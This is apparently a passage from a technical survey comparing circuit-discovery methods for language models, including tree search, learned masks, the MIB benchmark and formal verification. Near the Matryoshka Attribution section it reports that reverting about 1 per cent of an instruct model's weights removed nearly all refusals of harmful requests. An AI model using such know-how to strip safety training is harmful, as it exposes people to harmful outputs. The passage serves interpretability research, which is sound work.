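Forward selection ranks c and d last, but their rollouts give the highest average. Once c is in the set, adding d gives an average of 1.87, compared with 1.60 for e and 1.53 for a or b. Once the set contains both c and d, the search only has to try a or b to reach 2.0. The differences between these averages are small, so a few unlucky rollouts can still send the search in the wrong direction for a while.

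However, the search eventually tries neglected features again because the term ln N(s) keeps growing, and with enough runs it measures every set. Greedy search and narrow beams don't guarantee this. The researcher can also stop at any time and take the best set measured so far.

The tree wastes some computation because it has a separate path for each order in which the same features can be added. The search can reach {a, c, d} in six ways, and a set of ten features in 3.6 million ways. A program can avoid much of this waste by sharing one record among all the paths that lead to the same set.

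### Tree search on graphs

Some of the evidence for tree search as an explanation method comes from graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which looks for the part of the graph that matters most for a prediction. Its features are parts of the input rather than units inside the model.

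SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece, until the piece is small enough. To limit the choices, it considers only 12 removals at each step, which it picks by how many neighbours the nodes have. Its selection rule is

Q(s, i) + λ·R(s, i)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, i))

R is the reward of the subgraph that the removal would produce, and λ plays the role of C. R guides the search before a branch has any visits. SubgraphX needs no random rollouts because it follows this rule all the way down to a small subgraph. It repeats this descent 20 times and returns the small subgraph with the highest reward.

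The reward in SubgraphX is an estimated Shapley value. The method treats the whole subgraph as one player, adds it to random sets of nearby nodes, and averages the change in the prediction. Yuan and colleagues chose this reward to account for interactions between the subgraph and its surroundings.

The set that maximises this reward can differ from the set that maximises the kept-set value. In the five-feature example, {a, c, d} contributes 2.0 when b is absent but only 1.0 when b is present, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The set {c, d, e} always contributes 1.6. A perfect search with this reward would therefore rank {c, d, e} above {a, c, d}, although keeping {a, c, d} gives the higher value of v. F has no interactions among more than two features, so the Shapley value of any set in this example is the sum of its members' Shapley values. This means searching over sets gives the same answer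 as ranking the features one by one.

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX by removing the chosen nodes and measuring how far the predicted probability fell, a drop they call fidelity. They used 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms.

| Method | Fidelity | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.55 | 77.8 seconds |
| GNNExplainer | 0.19 | 16.2 seconds |
| PGExplainer | 0.18 | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training |

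SubgraphX also did best in five of six broader comparisons. But both rivals use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, not gradient attribution, so these results don't show that tree search beats gradient scores. The fidelity test also measures the damage from removing a set, and a reward based on contributions should suit that better than a test of what the set can do alone.

The choice of candidate removals also affected runtime and fidelity. On molecules from the same dataset, considering the 12 nodes with the most neighbours took 22 seconds and gave a fidelity of 0.61, while considering the 12 with the fewest took 107 seconds and gave 0.66.

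### A comparison with a gradient method

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, object that fidelity tests give the model damaged graphs unlike those it saw in training. A prediction may fall because the graph is unfamiliar, even if the missing part was unimportant. They instead trained new networks on only the edges a method had selected and tested them on complete graphs. They also trained networks on the edges the method had ranked lowest. If those networks also did well, the method had missed useful edges.

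Grad-CAM uses gradients to score the nodes and edges of a graph. On artificial graphs containing either a ring or a house shape, the edges Grad-CAM chose quickly restored accuracy, but so did the edges it ranked lowest. SubgraphX did better because the edges it rejected were much less useful. With a different type of network and a third shape added, both methods found the shapes, and retraining on SubgraphX's edges gave no better accuracy than retraining on Grad-CAM's.

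No method was consistently best across all the datasets and networks. Rezaei and colleagues found Grad-CAM relatively stable and recommend SubgraphX only for small graphs. One reason is that the subgraphs SubgraphX chose at different sizes didn't always overlap, which caused sudden jumps in accuracy. The lack of overlap could mean that the search found a good set at one size and a poor one at another, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since the best sets in the five-feature example don't nest either.

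The retraining test is also imperfect, because a new network may learn from edges that the original network didn't use. It measures which edges are informative, and these aren't always the ones the original network used. This comparison between tree search and a gradient method is therefore inconclusive, even for small graphs.

### Tree search on brain networks

*PIME* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) applies tree search to models that diagnose disorders such as autism and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each scan becomes a graph of 116 or 200 brain regions, with edges between regions whose activity rises and falls together. The model compares this graph with prototypes, internal examples it has learned for each diagnosis. After training, the search removes regions one at a time and gives a high score to sets of remaining regions that keep the model's representation close to the prototype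 the full graph matched.

With 20 rollouts, PIME typically reduced 116 regions to about 10, and 200 regions to about 16. Twenty rollouts are too few to try each of the 116 regions as the first one removed, so the result must depend heavily on how the search chooses its candidates. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the chosen regions with those from gradient attribution or greedy search, so we can't tell whether tree search was necessary.

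They do show that the results are fairly stable. When they doubled the number of prototypes from 14 to 28, nine of the ten regions stayed the same. They report this as a Jaccard similarity of 90 per cent, but the usual formula divides the nine shared regions by the eleven that appear in either set, which gives 82 per cent. A search can return a similar set each time even if a better one exists.

### Why thousands of features are a problem

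In the plain selection formula, an untried feature has N(s, i) = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so the search must try every possible addition to a set once before it repeats any of them. This is reasonable with five features, but the smallest Gemma examples have about 10,700 latents that change between two prompts. With 20,000 runs, the search could try each one as the first latent only about twice, which would give almost no information about which latents to add next.

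Random rollouts also become less informative. Suppose c and d are both necessary, and the search wants a circuit of 100 latents out of 10,700. If it starts with c and adds 99 others at random, the chance of including d is less than 1 per cent. The variation between rollouts then hides the advantage of c, which was visible with five features.

Gradient scores offer a way to decide where to look first. A researcher can turn them into a prior, a set of initial weights that add up to 1:

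P(i) = |g_i| / Σ_j |g_j|

Here g_i is the gradient score of latent i. Replacing the reward R in SubgraphX's selection rule with this prior gives

Q(s, i) + C·P(i)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, i))

An untried latent now gets a finite bonus proportional to its gradient score. If two latents have equal average results but priors of 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent, the search visits the first about 500 times before it tries the second. It can therefore explore combinations of promising latents without first testing thousands of unlikely ones. One backward pass gives the priors for all latents, and the researcher can recalculate them for each new set.

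But the prior can also carry the gradient's errors into the search. In the five-feature example, gradients at the all-off point give c and d a prior of zero, so the search never adds them and can't do better than 1.6. Gradients at the all-on point exclude a and b, with the same result. Integrated gradients give all five features nearly equal priors, which exclude none of them but provide almost no guidance.

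The researcher can avoid excluding any feature completely by dividing part of the prior equally among all features. The search can then reach every set, though it may take a long time to find sets that need several low-scoring features. The prior therefore works best when most features in a good set have at least moderate gradient scores.

SubgraphX and PIME search over parts of small input graphs, so their results don't show whether tree search, with or without such a prior, would find better sets of language-model latents than gradient attribution.

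### Learning a policy that chooses latents

Tree search starts again for each new problem, whereas a policy can learn from many prompts which feature to choose in a given situation. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy for Gemma-2-2B. At each token of the answer, the policy, a small network, reads the residual stream and picks one SAE latent, and the method adds that latent's direction to the activations. The policy gets a reward based on the final answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices of latent that led to high rewards more likely.

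The large number of latents, in the thousands, is a problem here as well, because the policy could settle on a few latents early without trying the rest. Cho and colleagues therefore limit its choices to a small group at first, then add any latent that becomes active as the model generates the answer.

The table shows results on two benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and the questions used here don't contain enough information to answer. HarmBench tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

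| Choice of latent | BBQ, ambiguous questions (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.2 | 41.5 |
| Random | 58.4 | 45.4 |
| Most active | 59.9 | 48.0 |
| Learned policy | 65.9 | 49.1 |

The policy clearly helped on BBQ, where the simpler choices did not. On HarmBench, even a random latent helped, and the policy's advantage over the most active latent was only about one percentage point. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the policy raised accuracy from 52.1 to 55.4 per cent, but most of this gain seems to come from avoiding invalid answers. When Cho and colleagues restricted the model to the permitted answer letters, it scored 55.2 per cent without steering and 55.6 per cent with the policy.

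Cho and colleagues don't compare the policy with choosing latents by gradient, so their results don't show whether the extra training is worthwhile. Unlike a circuit search, the policy finds latents that improve the answer when amplified, including ones that the model may not use for the task. In one case, steering with a latent labelled "emotional relationships" led to correct answers about speed.

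## Learning which features to keep by gradient descent

Greedy, beam and tree search choose features one at a time, which takes too many model runs when there are thousands of features. Mask learning adjusts the whole selection at once. Each feature gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the feature stays on. The researcher trains the masks by gradient descent so that the model still does the task while few features stay on, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The model's own weights don't change.

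### Training with a penalty on size

Let x_i be a feature's value on the current prompt and x′_i its replacement value, such as zero or its value on a second prompt. With mask z_i, the feature takes the value

z_i·x_i + (1 − z_i)·x′_i

Let L(z) be a loss that grows as the masked model gets worse at the task, such as the KL divergence from the full model's output, or the logit gap with its sign reversed. The researcher then looks for the masks that minimise

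L(z) + λ·Σ_i z_i

The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much keeping a feature adds to the objective. At each step, one backward pass computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every mask, and gradient descent adjusts each mask slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

On the first step, if all masks are 1, the slopes of the task loss with respect to the masks are ordinary gradient scores. On later steps, the slopes are computed with some features already partly off, so a feature's mask can depend on which others are missing.

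In the five-feature example, the loss is −F. Suppose λ is 0.65 and all masks start at 1. A mask falls if its slope in F is below 0.65. The slopes are 0 for a and b, 1 for c and d, and 0.6 for e, so a and b fall quickly, e falls slowly, and c and d stay at 1. When the masks for a and b reach 0.5, their sum is 1, and lowering them further would reduce the first term with a slope of 1. They stop there, while e continues to 0. The masks then show that the first term depends on some contribution from a and b, whereas attribution at the starting point would discard both because their slopes there are 0.

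Rounding can spoil this result. The masks of a and b are both 0.5, so a cutoff either keeps both or drops both. Keeping both includes one more feature than needed, and dropping both leaves only c and d, with a value of 1.0. If a had started at 0.9 instead, the masks of a and b would have stopped at 0.45 and 0.55, and rounding would have kept b, c and d, one of the best sets of three.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. If all masks start near 0, c and d have slope 0 and never rise, while a and b do, so the search ends with a value of 1.0. Starting them at 1 leads to a better set of three features, but that set is a local optimum too. With λ at 0.65, c and d add only 1 but incur a penalty of 1.3, so removing both would improve the objective, but lowering either one alone makes it worse.

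The penalty needs tuning as well. In this example, the best number of features to keep is four if λ is below 0.5, two if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and one if it is between 0.6 and 1. No value of λ makes three the best choice. A researcher who wants a circuit of a given size may therefore have to set a target size instead of a penalty.

### Edge Pruning

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to learn which edges between a transformer's components to keep. They trained masks over the edges to keep the KL divergence low, and replaced the values on masked edges with values from a corrupted prompt.

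A mask that ends up near 0.5 is a problem for any such method. One remedy is to compute the mask as σ(s/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function, s is a trained score and τ is a temperature that falls during training. A score of 0.5 gives a mask of 0.50 when τ is 50 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1. Edge Pruning instead uses the hard concrete distribution, which adds random noise and often produces masks of exactly 0 or 1:

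s = σ(⅔·log(u/(1 − u)) + log α),  z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and log α is the trained number for the edge. The second formula stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. When log α is 3, for example, about 71 per cent of the draws are exactly 1. The number of edges that are on changes in jumps, but its expected value changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can reduce it.

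The penalty compares the circuit's sparsity s, now meaning the share of edges removed, with a target t:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training raises λ₁ and λ₂ while the circuit is too large, which increases the pressure to remove edges. But Bhaskar and colleagues still had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each component that removes all its outgoing edges at once. Runs also tended to stop slightly short of the target sparsity t, so they recommend setting t above 1, even though a sparsity of 1 already means removing every edge.

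On IOI prompts with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small that matched the full model as closely as the next-best method's circuits but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also beat ACDC and edge attribution patching on Greater-Than. On two simpler tasks, including IOI with one template, it did better only for very sparse circuits. It perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers built to run known programs.

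Bhaskar and colleagues also used mask learning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, far too many for ACDC's greedy search to test one by one. Circuits with about 0.04 per cent of the edges matched the model's performance on logic puzzles. This is strong evidence that mask learning scales to larger models than greedy search does, but every new task needs another training run.

### The MIB benchmark

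The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods on circuits of a range of sizes, because one method may be better at 100 edges and another at 1,000. Its circuit tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task.

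Each prompt comes with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement values. The task metric is usually the logit gap between the right answers to the two prompts. A method ranks the model's parts, and the benchmark builds ten circuits from the ranking, which keep between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk,  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

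The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, with 0 being best. In practice, the integrals are approximated using straight lines between the values at the ten sizes.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. The circuit with half the edges has 40 per cent of the weight, while the four circuits with 1 per cent of the edges or fewer have a combined 1.4 per cent. Researchers usually want small circuits, because people have to read them.

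The table shows some of the original results. The last column gives the AUC for ranking the edges of a known IOI circuit above all other edges, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit.

| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
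| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS (learned masks) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average over both scores. The masks learned by UGS were competitive on CMD but not first, and they needed too much memory for the larger models. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have been run on too few prompts because it is so slow, and also that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. UGS considers many edges together and still didn't score best, so joint training alone was evidently not enough.

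*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark.

### One ranking for every size

Most mask methods aim for one size, so a researcher who wants ten sizes has to train ten times. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. Each feature has a score, which starts at 0, and each training step works like this:

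1. Draw a budget k at random, between one feature and all but one.
2. Give each feature the mask σ(s_i + c), choosing c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model on a pair of prompts with these masks.
4. Use a backward pass to change the scores so that the logit gap rises.

If three features have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every mask rises with the budget, and the order stays the same. The smaller sets of features are therefore contained in the larger ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. The method needs no sparsity penalty because the budget fixes the sum of the masks.

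Let g_i be feature i's slope times change, measured with the current masks in place. With plain gradient steps, the score changes in proportion to

z_i(1 − z_i)·(g_i − ḡ)

where ḡ is a weighted average over all features. A score therefore rises if the feature helps more than average. The factor z_i(1 − z_i) is largest when the mask is 0.5, so most of the learning concerns features close to the current cutoff.

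On the first step, all scores are equal, so with a budget of k out of n features, every mask equals k/n. Averaged over random budgets, the first update is a version of IG that gives more weight to the middle of the path. After that, the masks differ, and the slopes are measured at states that are not on IG's path. When Arora and colleagues switched off the learning, the average CPR for attention heads and MLPs on the benchmark's validation prompts fell from 2.06 to 1.33, close to IG's 1.30. Most of the advantage over IG therefore comes from learning the masks rather than from the starting path.

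In the five-feature example, the first update gives the same ranking as IG, with e first and the others tied. Further training can separate a from b, because any small difference between their scores grows. The ranking with the highest average value over sets of one to four features puts either a or b first, then e, then c and d, and the remaining one of a and b last. Its top one, two, three and four features have values of 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 2.6. This ranking correctly treats one of a and b as dispensable once the other is present, but it misses the best value for three features, 2.0, because the set that reaches it leaves out e, which the ranking puts second.

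This restriction may matter little in practice. Arora and colleagues used two other methods to train masks separately at several sizes. On average, 97 per cent of each smaller set also appeared in the larger ones for one method, and 90 per cent for the other. The sets these methods find are therefore nearly nested, but the best sets might not be.

Training took 500 steps for heads and MLPs, and 5,000 for edges, neurons or SAE latents, with one backward pass per step. IG with ten points on the path took 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes on the same benchmark, so learning which features to keep isn't necessarily slower than attribution. Ten times as much training raised the average CPR for heads and MLPs from 2.06 to 2.30.

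Tuning was harder for small units. The optimiser, Adam, divides each feature's update by the recent size of its gradients, so features with tiny effects get updates almost as large as important ones. Arora and colleagues had to change a setting that normally only prevents division by zero, because with the default value the method ranked neurons worse than plain gradient steps did.

### Heads, neurons and latents on arithmetic

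The method came first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses secret test prompts. Its average CPR for edges was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also compared methods on units that the original benchmark didn't cover. The table shows the average CPR for Llama-3.1 8B over four tasks: plain addition and sums with months, weekdays and hours. Gradient times input is the plain gradient score. Differentiable binary masking (DBM) uses the sigmoid with a falling temperature, and Node Pruning is Edge Pruning applied to units instead of edges.

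| Method | Heads and MLPs | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| IG | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Node Pruning | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.57 |
| DBM | 0.91 | 3.48 | 2.39 |
| Matryoshka | 1.52 | 5.94 | 4.95 |

For heads and MLPs, gradient times input scored about 0.14 on each of the four tasks, below random selection, while IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. For neurons, the plain gradient did slightly better than IG. This is probably because replacing a whole MLP is a much larger change than replacing a neuron, so the slope at the starting point predicts its effect less accurately. That explanation also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that the weak gradient methods disagreed with theirs about MLPs but not about attention heads.

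The advantage of learned masks is much larger for neurons and latents than for heads and MLPs. But CPR mostly reflects how well large circuits perform, so Arora and colleagues also define compactness. For each circuit size, they measure how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the second prompt's answer. They then average these rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the features counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 per cent. A method whose circuits preserved every answer down to 3 per cent of the features, and none below that, would score about 0.5.

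| Method | Heads and MLPs | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| IG | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Node Pruning | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DBM | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Matryoshka | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka, more small budgets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

On this measure, IG beats the standard version of Matryoshka for neurons and latents, and it beats the older masks in every case. The version of Matryoshka in the last row samples small budgets more often during training. This closes most or all of the gap with IG, but lowers the average CPR for latents from 4.95 to 3.22. The older masks do badly partly because each of these runs targeted a single size. On the original benchmark, Arora and colleagues also combined runs at many sizes, which helped but still fell short of Matryoshka and took about 50 times as much compute.

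These results give little reason to prefer a trained mask to IG for a small set of latents. The case for training is much stronger if the aim is the highest possible logit gap.

### Circuits that outperform the model

A CPR of 4.95 means that the circuits' logit gap, averaged over circuit sizes, is nearly five times the full model's. For edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, Matryoshka reached a CPR of 10.59 on the validation prompts. The scores are this high because the circuits leave out parts of the full model that work against the right answer.

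Such circuits can't be close copies of the model. The average distance from 1 is at least as large as the distance of the average from 1, so for any set of circuits

CMD ≥ CPR − 1

The GPT-2 circuits would therefore have a CMD of at least 9.6, far worse than random selection. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally does the task, including when it makes mistakes, should instead train the masks on KL divergence, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. That method might produce quite different circuits.

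Matryoshka also has an advantage because it trains on almost the same quantity that CPR measures. It raises the logit gap at budgets drawn evenly from all sizes, and CPR averages the rescaled logit gap evenly over all sizes. Gradient attribution uses the same gap to score features but never adjusts the set to increase it. Testing on new prompts guards against memorisation but doesn't remove this advantage. The comparison with DBM and Node Pruning is fairer, since Arora and colleagues trained those on the logit gap too.

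The replacement values are another shared choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that scores are sensitive to the ablation procedure, and masks trained with one procedure are probably fitted to it. A high score shows that the kept features can produce the right answer under that procedure. Other tests, such as removing only those features, are needed to show that the full model relies on them.

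One experiment in *Matryoshka Attribution* uses measures that played no part in training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with its base model. They masked groups of weights to find the changes responsible for refusal. A second model rated the generated answers, and because ratings have no gradient, the researchers used reinforcement learning.

Restoring 1 per cent of the weights to their base values raised the share of harmful requests the model answered on a separate benchmark from 27 to 99 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5 per cent. Expected gradients, a form of IG that samples one random point on the path for each example, also removed most refusals with 1 per cent of the weights. But it lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 74.7 to 47.5, whereas Matryoshka lowered it only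 to 71.7. This is better evidence that training finds a more specific set than attribution does, although it concerns weights rather than features.

### Testing pairs near the cutoff

A gradient ranking can also take some account of interactions without any training. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, do this for cross-layer transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder represents activations with sparse features, but it learns to replace the model's MLPs, and each feature can write directly to several later layers. Chen and colleagues first score each feature by its change between two prompts, multiplied by the slopes at all the places it writes to. For features near the cutoff, they then measure an interaction with up to eight features that are safely above it:

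M({i, j}) − M({i}) − M({j})

M measures how much of the task metric the features restore. A positive result raises the feature's score, while a negative one leaves it unchanged.

In the five-feature example, this would promote d if c were already in the set. It would not demote b when a is in the set, because the method ignores negative interactions. It would also miss c and d if both had low scores, since neither would be in the set to promote the other.

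The table shows the KL divergence from the original model on IOI, where lower is better, for different numbers of features kept per prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, 50 | Llama-3.2-1B, 200 | Gemma-2-2B, 50 | Gemma-2-2B, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gradient score with pairs | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

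Testing pairs helped with 50 features, performing about as well as the other methods did with 75, but made no difference with 200. Actually patching features one at a time was competitive only for the smallest sets. Chen and colleagues explain that transcoders are highly robust to changes in one feature, so most single effects are probably too small to rank reliably. Even the best sets of 50 recovered only about a third of the logit gap, with faithfulness of 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma.

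## What each method costs and how reliable its result is

The number of candidate features largely determines which methods are practical. The table shows how many model runs each method needs for one example, with 20,000 candidates and a circuit of ten. The last column is for a shortlist of 200 candidates already selected using gradient scores.

| Method | Runs, 20,000 candidates | Runs, shortlist of 200 |
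|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
| IG with ten steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | – |
| Ablating each feature once | 20,000 | 200 |
| Forward selection | 199,955 | 1,955 |
| Beam of ten | about 1.8 million | about 18,000 |
| Every pair | about 200 million | 19,900 |
| Every triple | about 1.3 trillion | about 1.3 million |
| Every set of ten | about 3 × 10³⁶ | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

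Forward selection takes ten rounds, with 20,000 runs in the first and 19,991 in the last. Backward elimination takes about 200 million runs, because it has to remove 19,990 features to get down to ten. ACDC tests each candidate once, so it would take 20,000 runs, but the researcher can't fix the size of the circuit in advance.

Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. A graphics processor can run many copies of a prompt at once, with a different set of features ablated in each copy. If a machine completes 1,000 runs a second this way, forward selection for one prompt takes a little over three minutes, and testing every pair takes 2.3 days.

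If the task metric is averaged over 100 prompts, these times grow to 5.6 hours and 231 days. Gradient attribution on the same 100 prompts takes well under a second. A researcher can first test all the candidates on ten prompts, then test only the best 1,000 on all 100. This cuts the first round of forward selection from 2 million runs to 300,000, though it may discard a feature that matters on only a few prompts.

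Mask learning doesn't fit in the table because the compute it needs depends on the number of training steps, not the number of features, and each training run covers a whole task.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls the search for an exact circuit an intractable combinatorial problem. Sun bases this claim on *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), which studies multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks without attention.

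Terms like the redundant one in the five-feature example can create such difficulty. Given any graph, we can create one feature for each node and add a term min(1, x_i + x_j) for each edge between nodes i and j. A small ReLU network can compute the sum of these terms, since min(1, u) = 1 − max(0, 1 − u). A set of features keeps the full value only if it includes the feature for at least one end of every edge.

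Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. So probably no fast algorithm finds the smallest circuit in every network.

This argument is about finding the exact minimum in the worst case. The problem may be much easier in trained models. If features hardly interact, as Ma and colleagues found for the strongest latents in later layers, ranking them by their individual effects gives nearly the best set.

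An approximate answer may also be good enough. The function built from the graph is monotone and submodular, so forward selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best value for any number of features. That guarantee no longer holds if each term is max(0, x_i + x_j − 1) instead, because then no feature adds anything on its own.

### Weaker kinds of minimality

A researcher can settle for a circuit that is minimal in a weaker sense. Hadad and colleagues compare four kinds of minimality, given a fixed test of whether a circuit is good enough. The table shows what their results imply for 20,000 features.

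| What we know about the circuit | Tests |
|---|---|
| At least one feature is essential | about 15 |
| Every feature is essential on its own | up to 200 million |
| No smaller set inside it is good enough | 20,000, if adding features never makes a good circuit fail |
| No smaller set anywhere is good enough | no practical limit in the worst case |

The first method puts the features in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more makes the circuit fail. It needs few tests, but most of the remaining features may be unnecessary.

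Suppose a circuit in the five-feature example is good enough if its value is at least 1.6. A single pass that tests a, b, c, d and e in that order removes a and b and keeps c, d and e. No smaller subset of {c, d, e} reaches 1.6, but {a, e} does with only two features.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of features whose removal makes the full model fail the test. If adding features never makes a good circuit fail, a circuit is good enough exactly when it includes at least one feature from every blocking set. The method works in stages:

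1. Removing any single feature leaves at least 1.6, so there are no blocking sets of one.
2. Among the pairs, {c, e} and {d, e} are blocking sets. The smallest set that includes a feature from each is e alone, but its value is only 0.6, so the search continues.
3. The triples add {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. The smallest sets that include a feature from all five are {a, e} and {b, e}, both worth 1.6.

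Choosing the smallest set from a list of blocking sets is also NP-hard, but Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often do it quickly. Finding the blocking sets is a bigger obstacle for SAE latents. Even if no blocking set has more than three latents, testing every triple among 20,000 latents takes 1.3 trillion runs.

### Guarantees from formal verification

Most circuit tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes might still fail on a slightly different input. Formal verification instead proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a fixed tolerance for every input in the region.

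They used this test in a greedy search that removes one part at a time, and compared the results with those of the same search using only sampled images. The networks were small image models with 8 to 72 parts, either neurons or filters.

| Network | Parts | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Sampled circuits that pass verification (%) | Time with verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
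| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 180 |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 991 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 2,971 |

The sampled search took less than half a second on each network. The verified circuits all pass by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But a sampled circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance anywhere in the region, so the low percentages don't show that these circuits are usually wrong. Each guarantee also covers only small changes to three images, not the whole task.

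Hadad and colleagues ran a similar test on the replacement values. They required the circuit to work with any activations that inputs in the region could produce in the removed parts. Only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages passed. This fits the earlier evidence that faithfulness depends heavily on the ablation procedure.

Proving such properties exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks too, but the verifier rarely ran out of time in these experiments. In the main tests on changed inputs, it left 1 to 5 per cent of cases undecided. This supports the point that worst-case hardness doesn't always matter in practice, although the largest network had only 72 parts. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

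### Using gradients to make a shortlist

A more practical compromise is to make a shortlist with gradients, then decide between the remaining candidates by intervening on the model. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, do this with two existing methods:

1. Score every edge with edge attribution patching.
2. Discard the edges with the lowest scores, using a very low cutoff.
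3. Use the scores to set the starting masks for the remaining edges.
4. Train the masks with Edge Pruning until the circuit is small enough.

They tested this hybrid on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94 per cent of the edges removed. Accuracy in the table is measured against a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit gap | KL divergence | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
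| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid took 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning and produced a circuit of almost the same quality, but it still took nearly 400 times as long as attribution alone. A shortlist probably helps mask learning less than it helps greedy search, because every training step still runs the model. In greedy forward selection, cutting 20,000 candidates to 200 reduces the number of model runs by about 99 per cent.

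The low cutoff seems to matter. On IOI, the model uses S-inhibition heads to stop the name-movers from copying the wrong name. Attribution alone missed some of these heads when the circuit had to be small, but the hybrid kept all four that Gu and colleagues highlight. This evidence is limited to one task and one small model, and they had not tuned the cutoff.

### Features that the shortlist leaves out

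A low cutoff can keep a feature with a small score, but not one with a score of zero. In the five-feature example, a shortlist of three based on the all-on scores leaves out a and b, so no search of that list can do better than 1.6.

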